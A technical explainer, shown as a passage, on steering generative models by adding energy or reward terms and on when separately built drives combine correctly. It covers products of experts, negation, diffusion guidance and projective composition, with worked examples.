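# Steering generative models by adding energy terms, and whether separately specified motivations combine reliably

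## What does it mean to steer a generator by adding energies?

A generative model is a program that produces new outputs (images, sentences, robot movements) resembling its training data. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution that assigns each possible output x a probability p(x), and running the model draws one output from that distribution. Steering the model means changing the distribution so that outputs with a desired property come up more often.

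One family of methods leaves the trained model, or base model, unchanged and adds a separate term for each goal, such as being polite, being accurate or avoiding violent content. Each separately specified goal is a drive. Difficulty arises when a designer checks several drives one at a time and then switches them all on together.

### Energy, score and tilt

The addition happens on a scale called energy. An energy function gives every output a number E(x), low for likely outputs and high for unlikely ones, and the probability follows from it:

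p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the normalising constant, the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for images or text, but most methods never need it because only differences in energy matter. An output one unit lower in energy than another is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the value of Z. Because total probability is fixed, lowering the energy in one region takes probability away from the rest of the space, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

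The score is the gradient of the log-probability, so it points in the direction that increases an output's probability fastest. It equals the negative gradient of the energy, and Z drops out because it does not depend on x. Langevin dynamics, a simple sampler, starts from an arbitrary point and repeatedly takes a small step along the score plus a little random noise. If the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, the points it visits follow p(x). Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn a score for each of many noise levels and use these scores to turn pure noise into a picture step by step.

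Adding two energies multiplies the two probabilities, and one line shows it:

exp(−E₁(x)) × exp(−E₂(x)) = exp(−(E₁(x) + E₂(x)))

The scores add as well, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

A drive often takes the form of a reward r(x), a number that is high for good outputs. Multiplying the base model's distribution p(x) by exp(λ r(x)) and renormalising gives the tilted distribution, where λ sets the strength of the drive. This is equivalent to adding −λ r(x) to the base model's energy. Suppose 1% of a model's answers include a safety warning, and the reward is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. With λ = 2, the odds of a warning rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so about 7% of answers now include one. The relative probabilities among answers with a warning don't change, nor do those among answers without one.

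A good reason to use the tilted distribution is that it is the exact optimum of a standard objective for language models, which is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this objective, and *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) uses the same target distribution for image generators. With two rewards, the exponents add, so each drive contributes one term to the sum.

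### Both, either and not

Building a distribution by multiplying others predates today's generators. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, used the name "product of experts" for a model that multiplies several simpler distributions and renormalises. Each expert can handle one constraint. In a model of sentences, one expert might enforce agreement between tenses, and another agreement in number between subject and verb. A sentence that breaks either rule gets a low probability from one expert, which makes the whole product low. Hinton also described a way to picture the product distribution. Every expert generates an output independently, and the outputs are discarded unless they all match. The outputs kept over many repetitions follow the product distribution. This procedure is far too slow to use in practice, and sampling has remained the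 hard part of working with products.

Hinton was comparing products with mixtures, which are weighted averages of distributions. To sample from a mixture, one picks a component at random and draws from it, so a sample needs to satisfy only one of the goals, whereas a sample from a product has to satisfy both. Mixtures are easy to handle, but they cannot be sharper than their components, while a product of many broad distributions can be very sharp.

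Mixtures also require knowing the relative scale of the component densities, which products don't. An energy is fixed only up to an additive constant, and while renormalising a product removes that constant, in a mixture it changes how often each component is picked (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). In their example, adding two unnormalised densities that were supposed to count equally gives the broader one a weight of about 0.72.

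Negation is the third operation. Subtracting an energy divides by a distribution, so E₁ − αE₂ corresponds to p₁(x) / p₂(x)^α, which favours outputs that are likely under p₁ and unlikely under p₂. The number α sets the strength of the subtraction. Negation is the least reliable of the three operations because it doesn't specify what should replace the negated concept. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the negation of "dark" could be a bright picture or random noise, and therefore always pairs a negated concept with a positive one. Even then, the result may not be a distribution if the subtracted energy grows faster than the energy that remains.

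### Two bell curves

A single number is enough to see all of this at work. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v, and take two experts, N(0, 1) and N(4, 1). Their energies, up to constants, are x²/2 and (x − 4)²/2. The sum is

x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = (x − 2)² + 4

Renormalising removes the constant 4 and leaves the energy of N(2, 1/2). The product is therefore centred at 2, two standard deviations from the centre of either expert, and is narrower than both.

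Changing the weights shifts the compromise between the two energies. If the second energy has a weight of three, the mean becomes (0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3 and the variance becomes 1/4. The table lists these results alongside those for the mixture and a negation. Its last two columns show how much of the probability lies within one standard deviation of each expert's centre, which roughly measures how well the result satisfies each drive.

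| Combination | Result | Between −1 and 1 | Between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | N(0, 1) | 68% | 0.1% |
| Second expert alone | N(4, 1) | 0.1% | 68% |
| Product | N(2, 1/2) | 8% | 8% |
| Product, second weighted 3 | N(3, 1/4) | under 0.01% | 50% |
| Even mixture | humps at 0 and 4 | 34% | 34% |
| Second without first, α = 1/2 | N(8, 2) | under 0.01% | 2% |

When each expert is used alone, 68% of its outputs fall in its own central range, but when the two are combined, 8% fall in each of those ranges. Both energies are unchanged, and there is no sampling error because the algebra is exact. Subtracting the first expert's energy to get "second without first" moves the mean to 8, four standard deviations beyond the second expert's own centre, although the phrase suggests the mean should stay roughly at that centre. At α = 0.9 the mean would be 40. At α = 1 the energy decreases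 without limit in one direction, so no distribution exists.

Renormalising also hides how bad a conflict is. If the second expert is changed to N(40, 1), the product becomes N(20, 1/2), which has the same shape as before, but its typical output is now twenty standard deviations from each expert's centre. Someone who looked only at the combined samples would see an ordinary narrow distribution. The discarded constant, which has risen from 4 to 400, would have shown the conflict.

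The compromise arises because these particular energies rise smoothly away from the centre. Dai and Du describe a different kind of energy, which is 0 inside a set of acceptable outputs and a large constant C everywhere outside it. If two such sets overlap, the summed energy is 0 on the overlap, so the sampler returns outputs that satisfy both requirements. If they do not overlap, the sum is C on each set and 2C elsewhere, so the sampler returns outputs that satisfy only one requirement, even though the designer asked for both. How a sum behaves when requirements conflict therefore depends on the shape of its terms, and testing each term on its own may not examine the part of the shape that matters.

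The compromise appears with trained networks too. In *Energy Generative Modeling*, Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) trained two energy networks separately on points in the plane, one with clusters at the four corners of a square and the other with clusters at four points on the axes. They then sampled from the sum of the two energies without retraining. The two sets have no cluster centres in common, and the samples fell on a ring with a radius between those of the two sets. Negation worked better here than it does with the bell curves. When they subtracted 0.35 times the first energy from the second, 4,973 of 5,000 samples fell near the second network's clusters and none near the first's. This is a toy problem in two dimensions, but it shows that learning the energies from data does not remove the conflict.

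### Where the term goes in

A designer can add a drive in three places. The first is the distribution over whole outputs, where a reward raises or lowers the probability of each finished image or answer. This defines the target exactly but does not provide a way to sample from it. The second is the update at each step, where a method called guidance adds a term to the score as a diffusion model removes noise, or to the numbers from which a language model picks its next token. In classifier guidance, the added term is the gradient of an image classifier. The third is the hidden activations, where the designer adds a steering vector, a fixed direction in the network's internal state that strengthens or weakens some behaviour.

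These three methods are not equivalent, so "adding a drive" can mean quite different things depending on where the addition happens. Entesari and colleagues note that adding vectors to a language model's last hidden layer can produce only a restricted family of distributions, and that the tilted distribution in general lies outside it.

### The appeal of modules

If adding energies worked reliably, it would be an attractive way to specify the values of an AI system. One team could write the term for honesty and another the term for avoiding harm, and each could test its own term and later replace it without changing the rest. Composition could also reduce how much has to be learned. Dai and Du consider outputs described by K conditions, each with M possible values. A single model has to learn from enough of the Mᴷ combinations, while a composed one needs only K × M separate parts. For ten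 conditions with five values each, that is 50 parts against nearly ten million combinations. There would be correspondingly fewer cases to test, provided that results for the parts carried over to the whole.

Developers already build systems like this. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) adds a safety energy to an image generator, using an existing vision model to detect concepts on a list of forbidden words and phrases. When a celebrity or copyright holder makes a new request, the operator extends the list without retraining anything. In the version built on the image–text model CLIP, the whole list shares one energy term, which roughly follows the closest match, so a new phrase does not add another term to a sum. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that values inside a language model's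 own activations are fragile because they keep changing as the model processes the task. It attaches a separate value module to a frozen model and reports that this generally cuts harmfulness scores by more than 70%.

Modules don't have to be added together, though, and some designers deliberately avoid doing so. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, train helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as three separate add-ons to a language model. They consider adding all three to the model's weights but reject this because they expect the add-ons to interfere with each other. Instead, a learned router sets how much each one contributes for a given input. That may well be a better design, but someone has to train and test the router with all three modules present, so building the modules separately saves less work.

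Hinton encountered a version of this problem in 2002. In simulations, the product of experts was far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when he trained each expert separately and then multiplied them than when the experts learned together from vague starting points. Hinton was trying to fit one data set, while a designer of values has a different aim. Still, his product of experts worked best when its parts had adapted to one another, and parts developed independently can't do that.

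### Three tests

"Do the drives combine reliably?" runs together three questions, and a system can pass on one while failing on another.

1. Meaning: does the sum describe what the designer wanted?
2. Sampling: does the procedure really sample from that sum?
3. Interference: does each drive keep its own effect, without side effects, when others join it?

The meaning test has no purely mathematical answer, because it depends on what the numbers represent. If 0 and 4 are the room temperatures two people want, relative to some baseline, then N(2, 1/2) is a reasonable compromise. But if they are positions on either side of a tree where a cyclist could pass, the same distribution steers the cyclist into the tree, and the designer should have used a mixture.

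Sampling can fail even when the energies are added correctly. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) concluded that the sampler, not the models, was why some combinations of diffusion models give poor results. Adding two models' scores at a given noise level does not give the score of their product with the same noise added, so the usual step-by-step procedure does not sample from that product.

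When discussing interference, it helps to distinguish side effects from interactions. A side effect is a change that a drive causes in behaviour it was not meant to affect, and a single drive can produce one. An interaction is a change in one drive's effect caused by the presence of another. Suppose politeness and length are both normally distributed across a model's answers, with a correlation of 0.6. A reward proportional to politeness that raises average politeness by one standard deviation will also raise average length by 0.6 of a standard deviation, even with perfect sampling, because the two are correlated in the base model. This is a side effect. Adding a second reward proportional to brevity produces no interaction, because the shifts from the two rewards sum, side effects included. The two bell curves do interact, because the effect of each expert depends heavily on whether the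 other is present.

Real systems show both problems. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that when two steering vectors are applied together, their target traits weaken by at least 15% under every method of combining them, and one trait often dominates the other. Side effects are common enough that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict them before anyone applies the vector. Both problems can occur even when neither drive contains a mistake, so testing each drive separately can miss them.

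## When does a sum of energies say what was wanted?

Image generators are the simplest setting for this question because the goals are easy to state. Suppose a designer has one model of pictures containing a dog and another of pictures containing a red hat, and wants pictures containing both. If x is the picture and c₁ and c₂ are the two conditions, the designer wants p(x | c₁, c₂), the distribution of pictures that meet both, but has only p(x | c₁), p(x | c₂) and the base model p(x).

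### Asking for two conditions at once

Bayes' rule gives the first step, where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor":

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x) p(c₁, c₂ | x)

The next step needs an assumption, which is that the conditions are independent given x. For someone who already has the picture, learning that one condition holds must give no further information about the other. Then p(c₁, c₂ | x) splits into p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x). Bayes' rule turns each factor p(cᵢ | x) into p(x | cᵢ)/p(x), again up to a constant, and the result is

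p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) p(x | c₂) / p(x)

The combined energy is E₁ + E₂ − E₀, where E₁ and E₂ come from the two conditional models and E₀ from the base model. We subtract E₀ because both conditional models give realistic pictures low energy, so a plain sum would count realism twice. Liu and colleagues used this rule to compose diffusion models, and stated the independence assumption in a single sentence.

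The assumption always holds when x determines whether each condition is met, as a clear picture determines whether it shows a dog and whether it shows a hat. It can fail when something outside x influences both conditions. Suppose the conditions are that a rater marked an answer polite and that the same rater marked it helpful, and this rater always gives both marks or neither. One answer gets both marks 90% of the time and another gets them 30% of the time. The second mark adds no information, so conditioning on both should favour the first answer by a factor of 3, but the formula multiplies the factors for the two marks and gives 9.

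Diffusion models run into a subtler version of the problem, because they need a score at every noise level and a noisy sample settles very little. Take a molecule with two measurable properties. Given the clean molecule, both properties are fixed and the assumption holds. Given only a noisy version, the value of one property narrows down which molecule lies underneath, and so carries information about the other. Yang and Fukumizu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, show that simply adding the two guidance terms is therefore biased in general. Their alternative uses the exact identity

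p(c₁, c₂ | xₜ) = p(c₁ | xₜ) p(c₂ | xₜ, c₁)

where xₜ is the noisy sample. In practice, the second guidance term starts from an estimate of the clean molecule that already takes the first condition into account.

They tested this on drug-like molecules with six target properties, three for energetic stability and three for drug-likeness, using two datasets that each label only three of the six. Each method generated 5,000 molecules, and a molecule counted as a success if all six properties fell within their target ranges. The best success rate was 76.0% with the correction for dependence and 58.7% without it. In a separate test on a mixture of bell curves, where the right answer is known, the two methods had nearly equal errors when the conditions were independent. When the conditions were dependent, the average error was 3.3 with the correction and 4.7 without it, although results varied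 a lot between repeats.

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to "or" and "not". Adding guidance terms is exact for "and" if the conditions are independent given the noisy sample at every noise level. "Or" and "not" need weights that change during generation. For "not c", the exact weight on c's guidance term is −π/(1 − π), where π is the current probability that the finished sample will satisfy c. At π = 0.9 the weight is −9, and at π = 0.01 it is about −0.01, so the push away from c fades once c is unlikely. With a fixed negative weight the push continues, which is why "second without first" overshot so badly with the two bell curves.

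On rendered pictures of simple shapes, variable weights raised the share of outputs satisfying an "or" between mutually exclusive conditions from 63% to 94%. For "not" alone, fixed weights did slightly better, at 99% against 96%. Alesiani and colleagues note that logical formulas in general have no exact composition. The guarantee covers formulas that break down into independent or mutually exclusive parts.

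### A correct sum with an unwanted result

Independence given x is a weak requirement in that two attributes can satisfy it and still be strongly correlated across the base model's outputs. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers are both frank (A) and harsh (B), 40% are neither, 10% are only frank and 10% are only harsh. The text of an answer determines both attributes, so they are exactly independent given x.

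The designer adds a reward of ln 4 for frankness, which multiplies the weight of every frank answer by 4. The four weights become 1.6 for frank and harsh, 0.4 for frank only, 0.1 for harsh only and 0.4 for neither, for a total of 2.5. The share of frank answers rises from 0.5 to 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, as intended, but the share of harsh answers also rises, from 0.5 to 1.7/2.5 = 0.68. So the designer adds a second drive, a penalty of ln 4 on harshness. The table gives the results, alongside those for a base model in which the two attributes are independent.

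| Drives switched on | Frank | Harsh | Frank and not harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated base: none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Frankness bonus | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Harshness penalty | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Independent base: none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Frankness bonus | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Harshness penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

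With the correlated base, the penalty cuts frankness from 0.80 to 0.65. The bonus multiplies the odds of a frank answer by 4 with or without the penalty, so on the odds scale the loss of frankness is purely a side effect of the penalty. The two terms do interact in the last column, which is presumably what the designer cares about. The bonus multiplies the odds of a frank answer that isn't harsh by about 1.7 on its own, and by about 2.5 when the penalty is already on. With both terms on, only a third of answers are frank without being harsh, compared with nearly two thirds when the attributes are independent in the base model.

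The designer could restore 0.8 and 0.2 by raising both strengths from ln 4, about 1.4, to about 2.5. But the 2.5 depends on how often frankness and harshness occur together in the base model, so a base model with a different correlation would need a different value.

### Combinations that no component contains

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) describes another limitation of the formula for two conditions. Its main example uses CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with simple objects on a plain surface. One model produces scenes with a single object at the lower left, and another produces scenes with a single object at the upper right. The designer wants one scene with an object in each place.

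Multiplying the two distributions can't produce a scene with two objects, because neither model gives such a scene any probability, and a product is zero wherever either factor is zero. Dividing by p(x) doesn't help, because the numerator is still zero. The derivation from Bayes' rule assumes a base distribution in which both conditions sometimes hold together, but they never do if every training scene contains only one object.

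Bradley and colleagues therefore start from what the designer wants to preserve. For each component distribution pᵢ, the designer chooses a function Πᵢ that extracts a feature of the output, such as the pixels around one location or the style of a painting. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i, the feature Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution when x comes from p̂ as when x comes from pᵢ. For an oil painting of a particular dog, the style should be distributed as in the model of oil paintings and the subject as in the model of the dog. There may be many such distributions or none, and the definition doesn't give a method for finding one. A projective composition can produce outputs that have zero probability under every component.

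The method they analyse needs one more ingredient, a background distribution p_b, which serves as the common reference for all the components:

p̂(x) ∝ p_b(x) × [p₁(x)/p_b(x)] × … × [p_k(x)/p_b(x)]

Each component contributes only the difference between its energy and the background's. Using the base model as the background recovers the formula from Bayes' rule, but other backgrounds are possible, and the choice matters a great deal.

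Another example with bell curves shows the effect of dividing by the background. Suppose x has two coordinates, both N(0, 1) in the background. The first component moves the first coordinate to N(4, 1) and leaves the second at N(0, 1), and the second component does the reverse. Multiplying the two components gives N(2, 1/2) in each coordinate, because the component that leaves a coordinate at N(0, 1) still pulls it towards 0. Dividing the product by the background removes that pull, so each coordinate is N(4, 1), as specified by the component that moves it.

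### The condition and why it works

Bradley and colleagues prove that the method succeeds under a condition they call factorised conditionals. Divide the coordinates of x into groups that do not overlap: one group Mᵢ for each component, and a remainder M_b. The condition has three parts:

1. Under pᵢ, the coordinates in Mᵢ are independent of all the others.
2. Under p_b, all the groups are independent of one another.
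3. Outside Mᵢ, pᵢ has the same distribution as p_b.

Sampling from pᵢ then amounts to drawing a background and overwriting the part in Mᵢ. If the condition holds, the composed distribution is

p̂(x) = p_b(x on M_b) × p₁(x on M₁) × … × p_k(x on M_k)

so every component keeps exactly its own behaviour on its own group.

The proof first uses the fact that pᵢ and p_b agree outside Mᵢ, so those parts cancel in the ratio pᵢ/p_b, which then depends only on the coordinates in Mᵢ. Multiplying p_b by this ratio replaces the background's distribution on Mᵢ with the component's and changes nothing else. Second, a diffusion model adds noise to each coordinate independently, so independent groups stay independent at every noise level. Composing the noisy distributions therefore gives the same result as adding noise to the composed one, and an ordinary diffusion sampler with exact scores draws from the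 right distribution. Without this structure, the two operations generally give different results, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points out, and the next section covers samplers designed to correct the difference. The designer doesn't need to know the groups, since the formula doesn't include them.

Under this condition, the components' score differences from the background are at right angles to one another. Bradley and colleagues show that right angles do not guarantee the independence that the theorem requires, although practitioners sometimes treat them as the test for safe composition. *Learning to Be Different* (2026), which composes diffusion models for choosing actions, adds that composition can succeed without right angles.

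For pixels there is a more exact criterion. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that a distribution composes in this way if and only if the score in each component's region depends only on that region's pixels and condition. This could be checked on a trained network by changing one condition and measuring whether the score changes in other regions.

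### Objects, colours and red hats

The CLEVR experiments show how much the background matters. With an empty scene as the background, models trained on single objects combined successfully to produce several, though the images got worse as the number approached nine. Objects cast shadows and can hide one another, so the regions are not quite independent, and this dependence grows with each object added. When Bradley and colleagues kept the same components but used the unconditional distribution (one object at a random location) as the background, the method failed completely, often producing no objects when asked for many.

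They explain the failure with a simplified case. Each of n components sets a different number in a list of n to 1 and the rest to 0, and the designer wants all n numbers to be 1. If the background is all zeros, the most likely output has 1 everywhere. If the background is the average of the components, the most likely output among those with the same number in every position has 1/n everywhere. Each component gives such outputs the same probability as the background does, so every ratio pᵢ/p_b equals 1 and the components have no effect.

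A third experiment used cluttered scenes of one to five objects, with the condition giving the location of only one. The unconditional distribution worked as a background because one guaranteed object among many random ones barely changes the rest of the scene. The method could produce scenes with more than five objects, though with visible flaws at high counts. In Bradley and colleagues' simplified version, which has n locations, each independently occupied with probability q, the unconditional distribution differs from the ideal background by an average squared relative error of (1 − q)/(nq). When q = 0.3, this error is 0.26 for nine locations and 0.02 for a hundred. Liu and colleagues trained on cluttered scenes like these, which helps explain why they succeeded with an unconditional background.

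Colours followed a less obvious pattern, which their names don't suggest. Yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. In the pixel data, yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects resembled the background in that channel, so they changed different coordinates from yellow objects.

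With SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but gave strange results with "photo of a horse". Both animal prompts specify the subject of the picture. These are single examples without a measured success rate, though Liu and colleagues had reported similar failures, such as when combining prompts for a bird and a flower.

### When the features are not pixels

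Some attributes, such as the style or subject of an image or the honesty of a paragraph, aren't confined to a fixed set of pixels or words. Bradley and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases. If some smooth, invertible change of variables turns x into features in which the condition holds, then composing the original distributions gives the correct result in those features, even if nobody knows the change of variables. This works because changing variables multiplies every density by the same factor J(x). The composition formula has k + 1 densities in the numerator and k in the denominator, so one J(x) remains, as it should for a density. A plain product of two densities would leave J(x)², and its result would depend on the choice of variables.

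This version of the theorem shows that the composed distribution is the right one, but it guarantees that a diffusion sampler can draw from it only when the change of variables is a rotation or reflection. Otherwise, noise that is independent across pixels is usually not independent across features, so the second step of the proof fails.

A further result, the non-smoothness lemma, shows that the component distributions can change gradually as noise is added while their composition changes almost at once. The counterexample resembles an experiment with coloured squares, in which each component places one square of its colour at a random location. Red is (1, 0, 0) in RGB and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so both use the red channel. With two possible locations, the correct composition assigns a probability of one quarter to each of four arrangements, two with the squares in the same place and two with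 them apart.

A little noise destroys this balance. If each cluster of outputs has a spread of roughly 0.1, adding noise of size 0.1 makes each same-place arrangement about 500 million times as likely as each separated one, according to the formula in the proof. A sampler that starts from heavy noise therefore moves toward the same-place arrangements. The separated arrangements regain their probability only when the noise has almost gone, which is too late for the sampler to reach them. In the experiment, red and blue squares combined properly, but red and yellow always gave a single yellow square.

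### Components that someone has to learn

All these theorems assume exact scores. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, tested what happens when a network has to learn them. In one test the data had two coordinates. The background had variance 1 in both, each component raised a different one to 10, and the correct composition had variance 10 in both. Bradley and colleagues' condition held exactly. The distance between the generated and correct distributions was 0.11 with exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 samples. A correction procedure designed for imperfect samplers raised the distance as high as 2.8 because it amplified the errors in the learned scores.

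The error arose because most of the composed distribution fell in regions that all three training distributions rarely reached, so the network had little data there. When the background was broad enough to cover the target, the learned scores gave an error of only 0.07. Rooms with furniture showed the same pattern. A couch and a wall painting combined fairly well when the training data included rooms with both. A couch and a coffee table, which compete for floor space, never appeared together in the outputs when rooms with both were rare in the data.

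Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no method applied only at generation time can fix this efficiently for ordinary diffusion models. Their evidence covers only small synthetic problems and one set of room images, so the conjecture may be too strong. It still matters to the case for modules, which is most attractive when the designer has no examples of the combination. They also found that separate networks, each trained on a single condition, gave larger errors than one network trained on all of them. Building the parts independently seems to increase error even when, in theory, they should combine correctly.

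### What the condition asks of two drives

A drive written as a reward fits the composition formula, with the base model as the background. Dividing the tilted distribution by the base model's leaves exp(r(x)), up to a constant, so adding rewards is the same as composing the tilted distributions. For two drives to keep exactly the effects they had when tested alone, the condition requires that each reward depend only on its own features of the output, and that the two sets of features vary independently in the base model.

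A designer can satisfy the first requirement by writing the rewards carefully, but the second depends on the base model. Frankness and harshness fail the second requirement in the correlated half of the table and meet it in the independent half, even though the two rewards are the same in both. Whether it is met may also differ from prompt to prompt. Honesty and kindness could vary independently in answers about train times and be tightly linked in answers about a bad diagnosis. A later section discusses whether human values divide into separate features at all.

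The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Soiffer and colleagues describe a looser structure in which the sum still has a clear meaning. If one drive changes only how often answers are frank, and the other changes only how often they are harsh given how frank they are, then adding them applies both changes, even though the attributes are correlated. In the earlier example, the designer could apply the harshness penalty separately within frank answers and within the rest, rescaling each group to its original share. With both drives on, frankness would stay at 0.8 and harshness would fall from 0.68 to 0.41. But the designer has to know that frankness is the attribute to protect in order to write such a penalty, so the second drive is no longer independent of the first.

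In *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) prove a version of the theorem for language models, in which the groups are positions in the text. In their simplest example, one model copies a string but changes every A to B, another changes every C to D, and the composed model makes both changes. For skills that depend on what has been written so far, such as applying one of two trigonometric identities in a proof, they assume that at most one skill applies at any point. Values such as honesty and kindness would often break that assumption. For example, when someone asks whether their first novel is any good, both values affect the probabilities for the same next word.

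## Does adding guidance at each denoising step give the intended distribution?

A sum of energies may describe exactly what a designer wants, but a program still has to draw samples from it. A diffusion model builds each sample over many steps, and guidance adds its terms at each step. In theory, this gives the intended distribution for a single condition at the standard weight. It generally does not once the designer raises the weight or adds a second motivation.

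### From noise to a picture

Training starts with a clean example x₀, such as a picture, and adds random noise to it:

xₜ = x₀ + √t z

Here z is standard normal noise, so t is the variance of the noise added. A network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the added noise. Subtracting the prediction from xₜ gives an estimate of the clean picture, x̂₀. After perfect training, x̂₀ is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced xₜ, weighted by their probability given xₜ. The score at that noise level is then (x̂₀ − xₜ)/t, which points from the noisy picture towards the estimated clean one.

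To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at a large t and lowers t in small steps. Each step from t to t − δ can be stochastic or deterministic. A stochastic step moves the sample by δ times the score and adds fresh noise of variance δ. A deterministic step moves it by δ/2 times the score and adds no noise. Two widely used samplers, DDPM and DDIM, take stochastic and deterministic steps respectively.

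With exact scores and small enough steps, both forms produce samples from the training distribution. This works because the scores at every noise level come from one distribution with different amounts of noise added, so each step turns samples at one noise level into samples at the next. If the scores do not come from a single distribution in this way, sampling is not guaranteed to give the intended distribution.

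### Two ways to guide

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. It needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, which estimates the probability p(c | xₜ) that the picture beneath the noise meets condition c. The sampler then uses

guided score = ∇ log p(xₜ) + w ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

where w is the guidance weight. At w = 1, Bayes' rule makes the right-hand side equal to the score of p(xₜ | c), so an exact classifier gives exact conditional samples.

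Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one network to predict the score both with the condition and without it, feeding in a blank marker when there was no condition. The sampler combines the two predictions:

guided score = s(xₜ) + w [s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)]

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals ∇ log p(c | xₜ), so the two formulas agree in theory. But published weights are not always comparable. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) points out that plain conditional sampling is w = 1 in classifier guidance but w = 0 in Ho and Salimans' numbering. In the text below, w = 1 means plain conditional sampling.

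Classifier-free guidance became the standard method for text-to-image models, but it is less modular than classifier guidance. Du and colleagues observe that a designer can attach a new classifier to an existing generator, whereas the classifier-free method requires knowing the conditions when training the expensive generator. This gives a designer who wants separately built drives a reason to prefer classifiers.

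Classifier guidance depends on the classifier's gradients as well as its predictions, so checking its accuracy on finished images would not show how it steers partly denoised ones. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports that classifier guidance mostly pushes samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where it is uncertain. In that study, different classifiers for the same classes could send samples along entirely different paths, and with a linear classifier at weight 1, a noticeable share of samples ended up in the wrong class.

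Designers usually set the guidance weight w above 1 because larger weights make pictures match their prompts better. The default for SDXL is 7.5. Guidance with weight w does not generally sample from p(x) p(c | x)ʷ, although the usual justification assumes that it does. That distribution, which is p(x) tilted by the reward log p(c | x) with strength w, would be a sensible target.

### Adding noise and multiplying in the wrong order

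Take two drives with distributions q₁ and q₂ over clean pictures. The designer wants their product, so the sampler needs the score of the product after noise has been added. Up to a constant, that noisy distribution is

∫ q₁(x₀) q₂(x₀) p(xₜ | x₀) dx₀

Adding the two noisy scores gives the score of a different distribution:

[∫ q₁(x₀) p(xₜ | x₀) dx₀] × [∫ q₂(x₀) p(xₜ | x₀) dx₀]

Adding the experts' scores at each noise level does not in general give the score of the noised product. Adding noise involves an integral, and the integral of a product is not in general the product of the integrals. Hinton describes a product as experts generating outputs independently and keeping only those that match. The correct procedure keeps pairs of clean pictures that match and then adds noise. Summing the scores instead corresponds to adding noise to each expert's picture separately and keeping the pairs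 whose noisy versions match. Quite different clean pictures can look the same under heavy noise, so a match between the noisy versions doesn't mean the clean pictures match.

A simple example uses two copies of N(0, 1). Multiplying their densities and normalising gives N(0, 1/2), which becomes N(0, 3/2) after adding noise of variance 1. The score of a normal distribution centred at 0 is −x divided by its variance, so the correct score is −x/1.5, or about −0.67x. With the same noise, each component becomes N(0, 2) and has score −x/2. These sum to −x, which is 1.5 times the correct score.

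At any noise variance t, the two scores are

correct: −2x/(1 + 2t)  summed: −2x/(1 + t)

The summed score equals the correct score at t = 0 and approaches twice the correct score as t grows. Suppose the noisy sample is at x = 3. At t = 1, the correct estimate of the clean value is 1, but the summed score implies 0. At t = 3, the correct estimate is about 0.43, but the summed score implies −1.5, which is on the opposite side of the centre from the sample.

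These errors accumulate over the run, and their effect depends on whether the steps are stochastic or deterministic. The correct final variance is 1/2. Solving the equations for small steps and a high starting noise level gives a variance of 1/3 for the stochastic sampler. The deterministic sampler's final variance shrinks towards zero as the starting noise increases, and is about 0.01 when the starting noise variance is 100. Both samplers would be exact with the correct score. For the earlier pair, N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the variances are the same but the distributions are centred on 2. The mean is correct in each case, so a test that checked only averages would miss the error in the spread.

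A single condition at w = 2 has the same problem, because doubling a drive's weight is the same as adding the drive twice. The probability p(c | xₜ) is an average of p(c | x₀) over the clean pictures that could have produced xₜ when noise was added. With w = 3, for example, sampling from the tilted distribution requires the average of the cubes of these probabilities, but guidance uses the cube of their average.

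Suppose one noisy picture is equally likely to become a clean picture with p(c | x₀) = 0.9 or one with 0.1, while another can only become pictures with 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so guidance gives the two noisy pictures equal weight. The averages of the cubes are 0.365 and 0.125, so the sampler should have given the first almost 3 times the weight of the second.

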